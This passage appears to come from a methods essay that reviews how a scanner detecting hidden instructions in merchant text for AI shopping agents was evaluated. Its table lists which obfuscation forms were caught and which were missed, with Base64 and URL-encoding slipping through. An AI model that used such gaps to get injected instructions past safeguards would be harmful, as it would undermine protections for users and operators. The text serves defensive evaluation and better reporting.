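A short table can stop readers from mistaking an untested transform for a safe one. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, include one in an appendix. They studied AI agents that shop through the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and they built a scanner that checks merchants' text for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. The scanner reads inputs, so the results don't carry over to a model's answers:

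| Form of the text | Result | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Detected | None needed |
| Zero-width characters | Detected | None needed |
| Full-width letters | Detected | None needed |
| HTML codes in place of characters | Detected | None needed |
| Prose in six languages | Detected | None needed |
| Code blocks | Detected | None needed |
| HTML or XML comments | Detected | None needed |
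| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly detected | Reassemble the pieces |
| Base64 | Missed | Decode first |
| URL-encoding | Missed | Decode first |
| Several encodings combined | Not tested | Decode repeatedly |

The table is more useful than a single detection rate because it shows the two misses and the untested combinations. But it doesn't give the number of items behind each result, so a reader can't apply the rule of three or tell whether "detected" means one example or a thousand.

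The table also has no column for harmless text in the same forms. Elsewhere, Louck and colleagues report no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, which by the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the false-alarm rate for such carts. On 50 deliberately difficult harmless texts, the scanner raised six false alarms, or 12%. Two of the six came from a pattern for matching commands in Hebrew, and two came from code blocks. The table lists both Hebrew prose and code blocks as "detected", so the scanner may have flagged some of that text because of its form rather than its content.

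AI developers describe new models and their safeguards in documents called system cards, and a table like this would fit easily into one. To be useful, each row would need to give:

- whether the classifier read prompts or outputs
- the number of matched pairs
- recall on the plain and obfuscated forms at the same threshold
- the false-positive rate on harmless text in the obfuscated form
- whether the developer had trained the classifier on that transform

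General red-teaming results, such as those in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, don't give the classifier's recall on Base64 or leetspeak, so an operator would have to mark both rows as unmeasured.
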